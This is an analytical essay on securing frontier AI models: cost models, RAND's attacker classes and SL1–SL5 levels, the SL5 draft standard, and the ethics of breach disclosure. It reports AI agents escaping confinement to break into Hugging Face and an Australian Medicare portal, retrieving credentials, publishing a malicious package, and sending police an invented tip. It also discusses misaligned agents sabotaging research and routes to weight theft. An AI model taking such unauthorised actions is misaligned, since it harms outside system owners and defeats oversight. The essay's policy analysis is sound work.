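Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model this kind of contest in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The defender moves first by paying for two abilities, finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. Depending on the costs, the defender does best by buying both abilities, one or neither, and the minimum spending that deters an attack is distinct from the defender's optimal spending. Their simulations show that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making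 it less likely. Faster repair is therefore worth more against an agent moving through someone else's servers, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, than against a thief who needs to copy the weights only once.

They also prove that testing and repair will eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each one, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 10,000 possible attacks and at least a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,221 rounds are enough to block them all with 95% probability. If new attacks keep becoming possible, each one is still eventually blocked, but there may always be some attack still open. The July incident resembled this second case, since the agents found a new way out soon after OpenAI closed the old one.

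Security spending can also prompt attackers to invest more. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the more AI a defender deploys, the more an attacker gains from investing in AI that weakens the defence. A developer that ignored this response would overestimate what its own spending achieves.

### Rivals, and the costs of security itself

A developer in a race also has to consider its competitors. Suppose a security project would prevent $200 million of a developer's own expected loss but delay its next model by six weeks. The delay would cost the developer $400 million in lost customers if it delayed alone, but only $50 million if its closest rival delayed too. The developer will not do the project alone, although it would gain if both companies did the work. A rule that binds both companies lowers the cost for each, but it works less well if a third developer, perhaps in another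 country, ignores it.

Besides equipment and salaries, the cost of security includes lost productivity and temporary shutdowns, which HSE counts as part of a company's sacrifice. For an AI laboratory, these may be the largest costs. If every $1 of security spending in the worked example also caused $1 of lost research, optimal direct spending would fall from $306 million to about $214 million, and the remaining risk would rise to 1.8%.

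Security can also harm outsiders. Investigators from METR needed access to OpenAI's systems to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tighter secrecy could keep such investigators out and remove a check on the company's own account. Restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws also delays defenders who would use it to fix their own software. The socially optimal level of security takes these losses into account, so it is not always stricter than the level that is best for the developer. The case for stricter security is clearest for controls that don't burden outsiders, such as removing weight access from employees who don't need it. Controls on who may study or use a model need closer scrutiny.

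### What the model can still decide

Willemson concluded that the Gordon–Loeb model remains useful, but that researchers need to find breach functions that match real situations, because there is no evidence that the original two do. Until such functions are found, no developer can calculate its optimal security budget to the nearest hundred million dollars.

A developer can still judge a particular control without knowing the exact probability of theft, by dividing the control's cost by the loss from theft to find the break-even point. For the developer with 300 copyists, limiting access costs $5 million and the total loss is $1.1 billion, so the control is worthwhile for society if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than about 0.45 percentage points. For the developer alone, the break-even point is 5 percentage points. Two people who estimate the reduction at 1 and 4 percentage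 points would therefore both conclude that the control is worthwhile for society but not for the developer alone. A regulator could require a developer to publish this calculation, including outsiders' losses, for each control it rejects.

The method gives little help with defences against a state's best hackers. Those defences would be very expensive, the damage from a theft could range from modest to catastrophic, and a determined state may keep trying whatever the odds. A break-even probability is still easy to calculate, but nobody can say with confidence whether the real probability is above or below it.

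## Security levels defined by the attacker to be resisted

A developer that cannot estimate the chance of a theft can still choose an attacker to resist. It works out what that attacker could do and installs security that would probably stop them. The EU's Code of Practice uses this method when it requires companies to name the attackers they intend to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale for this method that Google DeepMind's framework and the outside estimates of labs' security both use.

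### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, labelled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can.

| Class | Who carries out the operation | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
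| OC2 | One capable professional with their own hacking tools | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, with a state's help | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
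| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, using infrastructure a state has built over decades | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

Each OC class describes an operation rather than an organisation, since the same agency might spend $10 million on one target and $1 billion on another. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Developers therefore have to judge how much a state wants their model as well as how skilled its hackers are.

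Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. RAND says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" stop all or most of the attackers in the matching class, but describes SL5 more cautiously as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

RAND puts insiders and criminal gangs in the same category, OC3, because it thinks defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 requires both sets of measures, so a company that excludes employees with access to the weights from the attackers it aims to resist, as Anthropic did in May 2025, has not reached SL3 on this definition, however well it defends against gangs.

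### 38 ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers listed 38 routes by which a thief could reach a model's weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Routes | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the maker does not know about (a "zero-day") |
| Taking over existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a backdoor in an encryption product |
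| Going around the access-control system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Working out a model's weights from its answers |
| Reaching closed networks or hidden data | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the company builds on |
| Recruiting or coercing people | 5 | Training a spy to apply for a job |

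An attack route was included only if it had a real-world precedent, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret cases. Many routes are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Strong defenses against one group of routes do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one complete path. The breach of the password company LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

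RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six national security officials, to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score reflects the chance that a single operation could use the route against an average technology company with SL1 protection and get closer to the weights, given whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, let them debate in workshops, and settled on a rough average after discarding claims that known attacks contradicted.

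RAND used the scores to help assign protective measures to security levels. In general, a measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals can leave those eight unblocked.

The scores are informed opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed about what states can do, especially by exploiting leaked signals and large stocks of zero-days. RAND suspects its assessments understate the threat, because many of the national security experts said the public never hears of most major state attacks.

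Each score also covers one attempt. If 20 gangs each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. The attacker classes are defined by numbers of people, months and dollars, and AI tools let attackers do more with each. Under SL3, a company has up to seven days to install a critical update on its production systems. That was strict in 2024, but a lone criminal using AI tools has since completed an attack in less than half that time. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attack routes might change substantially, so the benchmarks need regular revision.

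### Access to the weights at each level

The rules on who can reach the weights show how the levels differ in practice.

| Level | Who can reach the weights | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Groups of employees who need access | A password and a second proof of identity; a log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | The whole relevant development team | Weights stay on servers; staff connect through the internal network with a physical security key; the company blocks or hunts down stray copies |
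| SL3 | At most 100 people through an interface with limited output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Software that lets people use the weights without reading them out, or a sealed-off room; several people must approve each full copy |
| SL4 | As SL3, with no outside companies | Weights stay on physically separate machines; hardware caps everything that leaves, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year |
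| SL5 | Nobody without another authorised person present | A completely isolated network, or a sealed device that runs the model but cannot release its weights |

The largest change comes at SL3. From that level upwards, the company not only limits who may open the file but also tries to stop those people from taking it away. The developer whose 300 employees can copy the weights might satisfy the SL2 rule if they all work on the model, but it would be 280 people over the SL3 limit. Reaching SL3 would also make its researchers' work less convenient, since many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights.

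Output limits work because model weights are enormous files. RAND suggests giving approved researchers a quota of, for example, 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 83 years to copy out a 1-terabyte model at that rate, but 50 researchers working together, the most accounts RAND's example allows, would need only 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. At a tenth, the 50 researchers would need two months.

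RAND's ceiling for an isolated SL5 network is also 50 gigabytes a month. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, so the ceiling is only a backstop. It offers little protection for a 1-terabyte model but more for larger ones.

Some of the experts believed that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought output limits were extremely useful, and others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

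The higher levels also require layers of defence that should each hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because RAND expects states to have many zero-days ready. The system fails the test if testers break any one layer.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale, with the same five classes of attacker, to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working model at once, stolen methods require chips and engineers to use, but the thief can apply them to every later model.

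A company can keep its weights, which are one huge file, in a few places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also too short for their size to protect them. Experts at the team's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through a casual conversation at a party. Output limits barely help, because one that RAND suggests for a server holding weights, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let through well over 100 pages of plain text each hour.

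The team lists 44 routes of attack. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to know-how:

- learning it from former employees
- drawing it out of current employees in conversation
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside the company
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks it

The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

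The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the two lowest levels for know-how, most measures are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect disloyal employees. The top two add isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company can choose a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

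These restrictions are probably more burdensome than guarding a file, because research depends on people talking to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which ideas deserve such protection, and they note that publishing some ideas benefits science. Their evidence is also more limited than the 2024 report's. It rests on 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, and on yes-or-no ratings that the team converted to a five-point scale.

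### The SL5 standard

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's outline into requirements that a company could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. The acknowledged contributors include the security chiefs of OpenAI and the data-centre company Fluidstack, and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed does not imply endorsement.

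The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Each entry repeats an existing control, then adds guidance for SL5 or fills in a blank that NIST leaves to the user. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation chooses. The overlay applies this control to operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance.

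The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, counting NIST's "enhancements" separately. A company that met all 43 still would not reach SL5, because this version covers only the controls that take years to prepare. Later versions will add the rest, starting from an existing Defense Department baseline.

The draft puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so engineers cannot try a new command on the spot. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

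This cap may rule out training one model across several sites, since the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work if couriers carried updates between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative. They have not set a figure for the cap, which depends on the model's size.

Another control limits computers' radio signals, which can reveal what the computers are processing. The draft adds that an advanced model might shape these signals to send hidden messages. Racks that process the most sensitive models must weaken the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The rooms around them follow American intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities. Wireless devices and nearly all windows are banned, people enter through double-door vestibules, and at least two cleared people must be present at all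 times.

To protect a model, the chips must stop the host computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on a secure area of the main processor, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. A research design from 2024 removes the dependence on the main processor, but it is a laboratory prototype and far from ready for use across a data centre.

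The work starts early because of these requirements. Builders should put shielding into a room during construction, and a chip maker must add security features before it finalises a design, which can be years before the chips arrive. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would pay for buildings and hardware in advance but put off most of the disruption to its researchers until a model required SL5.

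### Choosing a level and a date

RAND's scale does not determine which level a model needs, and Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide which models to protect at SL5. The choice depends on what someone could do with a stolen copy and who would want one enough to try to steal it.

If a model helps people with basic training make known biological weapons, the most worrying thieves are terrorists and criminals, which points to SL3. If a model can do AI research by itself, states have a strong reason to steal it, and the Task Force's main use case for SL5 is a laboratory approaching that point. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework went no higher than SL4 for such models, so which level a capability requires is far from settled. The right level for a model can also fall over time as open models catch up with it.

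Defining a security level by the attacker it must resist makes it unnecessary to estimate the probability of theft, but someone still has to estimate the cost of keeping out OC5 attackers and decide whether it is worth paying. A developer can check that decision with the break-even method. If moving from SL4 to SL5 cost $1 billion a year and a theft would cost society $25 billion, the move would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 4 percentage points.

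Security has to be in place before a model is finished, because a thief can copy the model partway through training. Under most companies' frameworks, security is strengthened only after a test finds a dangerous ability. This can work when the next security level takes weeks to reach. At SL5, waiting for the test would leave the model exposed for six months under the Task Force's plan, and for years without any preparation, so a developer has to act on forecasts of what its models will be able to do.

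Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right and the first SL5 facilities open in 2029, the models will exist before the facilities that could protect them at that level. Developers would then have to delay training or accept a lower security level. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but it advises companies that need several levels within a few years to start early on the slowest items. The advice to start early probably applies to most labs, which outsiders rated between SL2 and SL3 as recently as 2025.

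### Whether anyone can keep out a state

Intruders have broken into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Some of RAND's experts concluded that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At the other extreme, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker.

A security level can be useful even if some attacks would still succeed. RAND requires an SL5 system to stop most top-priority operations. A defence that forces a state to mount an OC5 operation also uses up one of the few it can run. Delay helps too, because if a model takes two years to steal, free models may be better by then. These arguments are good for most models but weaker for one that can automate AI research, because a state might well make stealing it a top priority and even a short lead could be valuable.

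Whether SL5 is attainable also depends on how a company uses its model. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For models that serve customers, it recommended a sealed device that would run the model without releasing the weights, but knew of nobody who had built one.

The Task Force's draft covers training, research and internal use, with no publicly accessible systems on the protected network. The Task Force reasons that a laboratory close to automating research will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access. If a company reaches SL5 by 2029, it will probably do so for a model it uses only internally.

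Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, whether screening can catch data an attacker has poisoned to corrupt a model, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites. A state could exploit a weakness in any of these defenses.

### What it means to claim a level

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, but describes it through a long list of controls. A company could install everything on the list and announce that it has reached SL3 without being able to stop that attacker. Target, for example, held a security certificate while thieves were in its network. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which matter most, so a company that has installed 90% of a list may still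 lack the most important ones.

The lists do include attempts to break in, so they test more than a company's paperwork. SL2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside firm. At SL3, an elite outside team gets employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. At SL4, the company tests the protected area by running software inside it that tries to copy itself and reach the internet, and by having staff try to smuggle information out by hand.

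Tests by hired teams are least convincing at the highest level, because no such team can reproduce 1,000 specialists working for years with a state behind them. The SL5 draft also lets a company's own security chief or site security manager certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. Until an outsider certifies the facilities, a claim to have reached SL5 will rest mainly on the company's own judgment.

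### Help from governments

RAND expects that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures to protect know-how at the top two levels may require it too. Governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and the NSA's strongest certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors.

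The draft standard offers private substitutes where it can. A company can put two commercial encryption devices from different makers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the link. It can also sort its staff into five sensitivity levels and screen them with a questionnaire modelled on the government's. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited. It also raises the separate problem of fairness to employees.

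A developer cannot reach the highest level without state help, but that is not a reason to abandon the level. A more serious problem is that RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief. A government that helps guard a model learns how the company guards it, and may want the model for itself. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

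### Thieves outside, agents inside

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposes the largest gap in these levels. RAND's 2024 report deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. OpenAI's agents did not need to take any weights, because a model can stay on its owner's servers while its commands run on someone else's. A data cap of 50 gigabytes a month will slow the theft of a terabyte of weights but won't stop an agent whose commands take up a few kilobytes. A company could meet RAND's rules on access to weights at SL3, or even SL4, and still give its agents internet access.

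The overlap is larger at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and say that defences against states would also do much to contain it. In their design, the protected network has no outside connections, so agents inside it could not have attacked Hugging Face over the internet. But the draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models, and it deliberately lets models write and run research experiments outside the enclaves without full human review of the code. The experiments run in confined environments with few privileges. If that confinement failed, as OpenAI's did in July, agents could still leave each other messages, take over shared machines or sabotage research inside the sealed network.

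## Ethical outcomes as a standard

RAND's security levels concern theft, but poor security also hurts people who own nothing a thief would take. The standard of ethical outcomes measures a developer's security by its effects on everyone, including people who have no contract with the company and no say in its decisions. It counts both injuring people and exposing them to danger without a good enough reason, even if nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a careless company could pass by luck.

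### Adding up losses and asking who bears them

The social optimum also includes everyone's losses, but it depends only on the total. Cost-benefit analysis usually rests on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

For the developer with 300 copyists, limiting access costs $5 million a year and prevents an expected $22 million in losses, $20 million of which would fall on outsiders, so both standards require it. If limiting access cost $30 million, the socially optimal choice would be to leave the gap open, but outsiders would then bear an expected loss of $20 million a year so that the company could save money. The company could leave the gap open and buy insurance that pays those outsiders in full, which would give them much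 less to complain about. At a fair price of $20 million, and after its own expected loss of $2 million, it would still be $8 million better off than if it limited access. If it keeps the whole saving, the total expected cost is the same, but the company fails the ethical standard.

Compensation cannot repair some losses, such as a death or the exposure of a medical record, so the standard also needs limits that no benefit to other people can override.

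Forbidding every risk that strangers have not agreed to would be absurd, since nobody could then drive a car. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested a narrower rule. Drivers expose one another to roughly equal danger, so they owe each other nothing for the danger itself. But someone who imposes a greater danger than others impose in return, or a different kind, should pay for the injuries it causes. Hugging Face posed no comparable danger to OpenAI.

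### What OpenAI owed Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, a routine research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the answer and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It found a way to run commands without an account or password on the server of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it read internal files.

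The incident seems to have done little harm to individuals. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. The way OpenAI disclosed the incident is harder to defend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

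| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
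| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a fair reason to delay publication but a weak one to delay telling the server's owner. While the vulnerability stayed open, anyone else could have used it, and OpenAI could not close it. A short warning marked as provisional would have put little burden on the company. OpenAI has since been faster. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

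The content of the notice matters too. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's statement at the end of the month, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

The government also had to revise its understanding of the other sites that OpenAI's agents visited. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described the contact with three of them as "entirely normal", involving only public information. OpenAI later reported that agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, though the company says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be public.

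Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these. Those are reasonable standards for a developer reporting to the owner of a system its agent has entered. The developer should also correct its early account if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

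The government commissioned a rapid review in September, but the public cannot read its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian, Reuters and official documents, notes that ministers released only the 18 recommendations. Besides the reporting duty in the Australian plan for legislation, the review proposed two things that bear on disclosure:

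- Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman explains that existing "limited use" rules restrict how the authorities can use volunteered information against the company that supplied it.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct and that did not take reasonable steps to stop it.

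A company that fears prosecution has a reason to stay quiet about a failure, but one with too much legal protection has less reason to prevent harm. A sensible compromise would protect companies when they report a failure while still holding them responsible for it.

Without the findings, nobody outside government can see how the review reached its conclusions, or what it concluded about the agencies that took nine days to alert the prime minister's office. The government owes Australians an account, as does OpenAI.

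The law barely covered these events. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

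### People who never agreed to a test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. It announced the results on 30 July, according to Clearwater (2026), a security consultancy. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests going back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public store for Python code, and 15 systems ran it. The package is more troubling because a developer cannot know in advance whose computers will install something from a public store.

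Anthropic did not intend any of this, which affects how much blame the company deserves but not the work needed to clean an infected server.

Penetration testers work with written permission that lists the systems they may attack. A developer cannot get permission from every owner of a computer on the internet, so when it tests an agent's ability to attack systems, it can respect consent only by keeping the agent off the internet. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Menlo Report* (2012), which adapts the ethics of medical experiments to computer research, says researchers should respect people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects. Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case were affected in this way.

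If isolation fails, the developer owes the victims prompt notice, the logs they need to trace what the agent did, and the cost of repairs, without making them sue for it. OpenAI offered Australia less. *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (News, 2026) reports that the company promised resources for the affected agencies, a taskforce on AI risks, and credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. If agencies can spend the credits only on OpenAI's services, the offer is partly a way to gain customers.

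Some test failures harm people without any break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anyone may submit the police tip form, so the model did not have to get past any protection, and a count of security breaches would probably leave the incident out. But a false tip can waste detectives' time and put an innocent person under suspicion. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

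### What strong security costs employees

Strong security protects outsiders partly by restricting insiders, as with the vetting, monitoring and travel limits at RAND's higher security levels. Unlike Hugging Face, employees have a contract, earn a salary and can leave. But agreeing to surveillance to keep a job is weak consent, and employees' relatives do not consent at all, although a government-style questionnaire includes questions about them.

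Vetting also creates records that attackers may want to steal. In July 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had never applied for a clearance, and most of those were applicants' spouses or partners.

Screening also flags innocent people. Suppose a developer's 2,000 employees include two spies, and its screening catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 40 loyal employees. If having relatives abroad is one of the warning signs, most of the 40 would be immigrants. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and acknowledged that the programme had contributed to a perception of bias against people with ties to China.

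Whistleblowers are also at risk. Software that flags an employee who collects internal documents and contacts an outsider will flag someone who is about to report a danger to a regulator.

Vetting can still be justified when a state might recruit an employee, but controls that restrict what anyone can do with the model weights are preferable to controls that monitor people. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 300 to RAND's limit of 20 would protect the weights better and reduce the need for intrusive checks on the other 280. Output limits also work without anyone reading private messages. Where a developer must screen its staff, it owes those it rejects a reason and an appeal to someone outside the security team.

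### A secure model in the wrong hands

Even if a developer prevented every theft and escape and treated its staff fairly, it could still harm people by renting its model to a government that uses it to track dissidents.

Security can also concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a state, and they count exclusive access to powerful capabilities among the main risks. Strong protection of model weights deliberately makes access exclusive. If a company used a model only internally, on a sealed network, almost no one outside the company could see it either.

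Weak security would be a poor remedy for misuse by a developer's own leaders, because the most capable thieves would get the model. It would be better to apply the controls to those leaders too. If copying the weights requires two people's approval, that rule should cover the chief executive, and neither approver should depend on the other for a job. Someone independent should also be able to find out what the company uses the model for. A developer could reach RAND's highest security level without taking either measure.

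### Principles and ethics washing

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2026, are an attempt to write down what AI should do for people. King Charles gathered AI leaders at a house in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which arranges private policy discussions, facilitated confidential talks until the text was ready. Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) summarises the ten principles as calling for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, a fair sharing of its benefits and burdens, and human responsibility for the highest-stakes decisions. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch.

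The line most relevant to security, quoted by The National, is that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This could cover the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May that agents were finding unauthorised routes to the internet, so misconduct by another agent in June was arguably foreseeable. But the sentence doesn't specify how large a developer's share is or who determines it. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are meant to help people ask the right questions, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

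Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical language that makes a company look responsible without changing what it does. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) distinguishes it from "ethics shopping", picking whichever principles fit one's existing behaviour, and "ethics lobbying", promoting self-regulation to delay or weaken laws. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who helped write the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, called the drafting process ethics washing because the final text had dropped its non-negotiable red lines. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns that people who see companies abuse ethical language may make the opposite mistake and dismiss ethical argument altogether.

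It is too early to say whether the Dumfries principles are ethics washing. Their private drafting and lack of penalties are grounds for suspicion. But OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, which is an odd position for companies hoping that principles will prevent legislation. Such a duty may also suit them, since it would bind their rivals too.

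### Ethics-based auditing

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Floridi and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to distinguish genuine commitment from the appearance of it. An ethics-based audit is a structured assessment of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Auditors may examine the reasoning behind a system's decisions, its code, or its effects on people. To apply the Dumfries line on foreseeable harms, auditors examining effects would ask a developer to list every incident that affected an outsider, when it learned of each one, whom it told and what it paid.

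*Operationalising AI Governance Through Ethics-Based Auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is a 12-month case study of the drug company AstraZeneca. The main difficulties also arise in other kinds of corporate governance. The company had to harmonise standards across a decentralised organisation, decide what the audit covered, manage internal communication and change, and measure actual outcomes. The last is the most serious for this standard, because an audit that cannot measure outcomes will end up checking paperwork. The study covers only one company, which took part willingly, and a reluctant one would probably be harder to audit. An audit against vague principles is also weak, because almost any company could pass it and then advertise the result.

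### What can be counted

Ethical outcomes can only partly be measured, but a developer can track several of them, as long as readers know how each figure can mislead.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Organisations entered, systems altered, people whose data an agent read | The count rises when the company searches harder |
| Time to notify | Days from the breach and from its discovery until someone able to act knows | An early notice may be wrong or incomplete |
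| Remedy paid | Money, repair work and evidence handed over | Credits or publicity can pass for compensation |
| Staff complaints | Number, outcome, and whether the person who complained still works there | Few complaints may mean that people are afraid |

The number of outsiders harmed needs the most care. OpenAI's statement in late September described activity at four Australian government bodies, and by 10 October Bot Mutiny was referring to a notice about a sixth site. OpenAI was still reviewing its records, so the increase partly reflects a longer search. A regulator that punished developers for a high count would give them a reason to stop looking. Developers should therefore publish how much they searched alongside what they found.

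Time to notify also depends on the starting point. OpenAI gave notice 29 days after its internal record, but 83 days after the breach. The shorter figure measures its candour, while the longer one also reflects how well it monitors its agents. A company that published only the shorter figure could look prompt because it detected very little.

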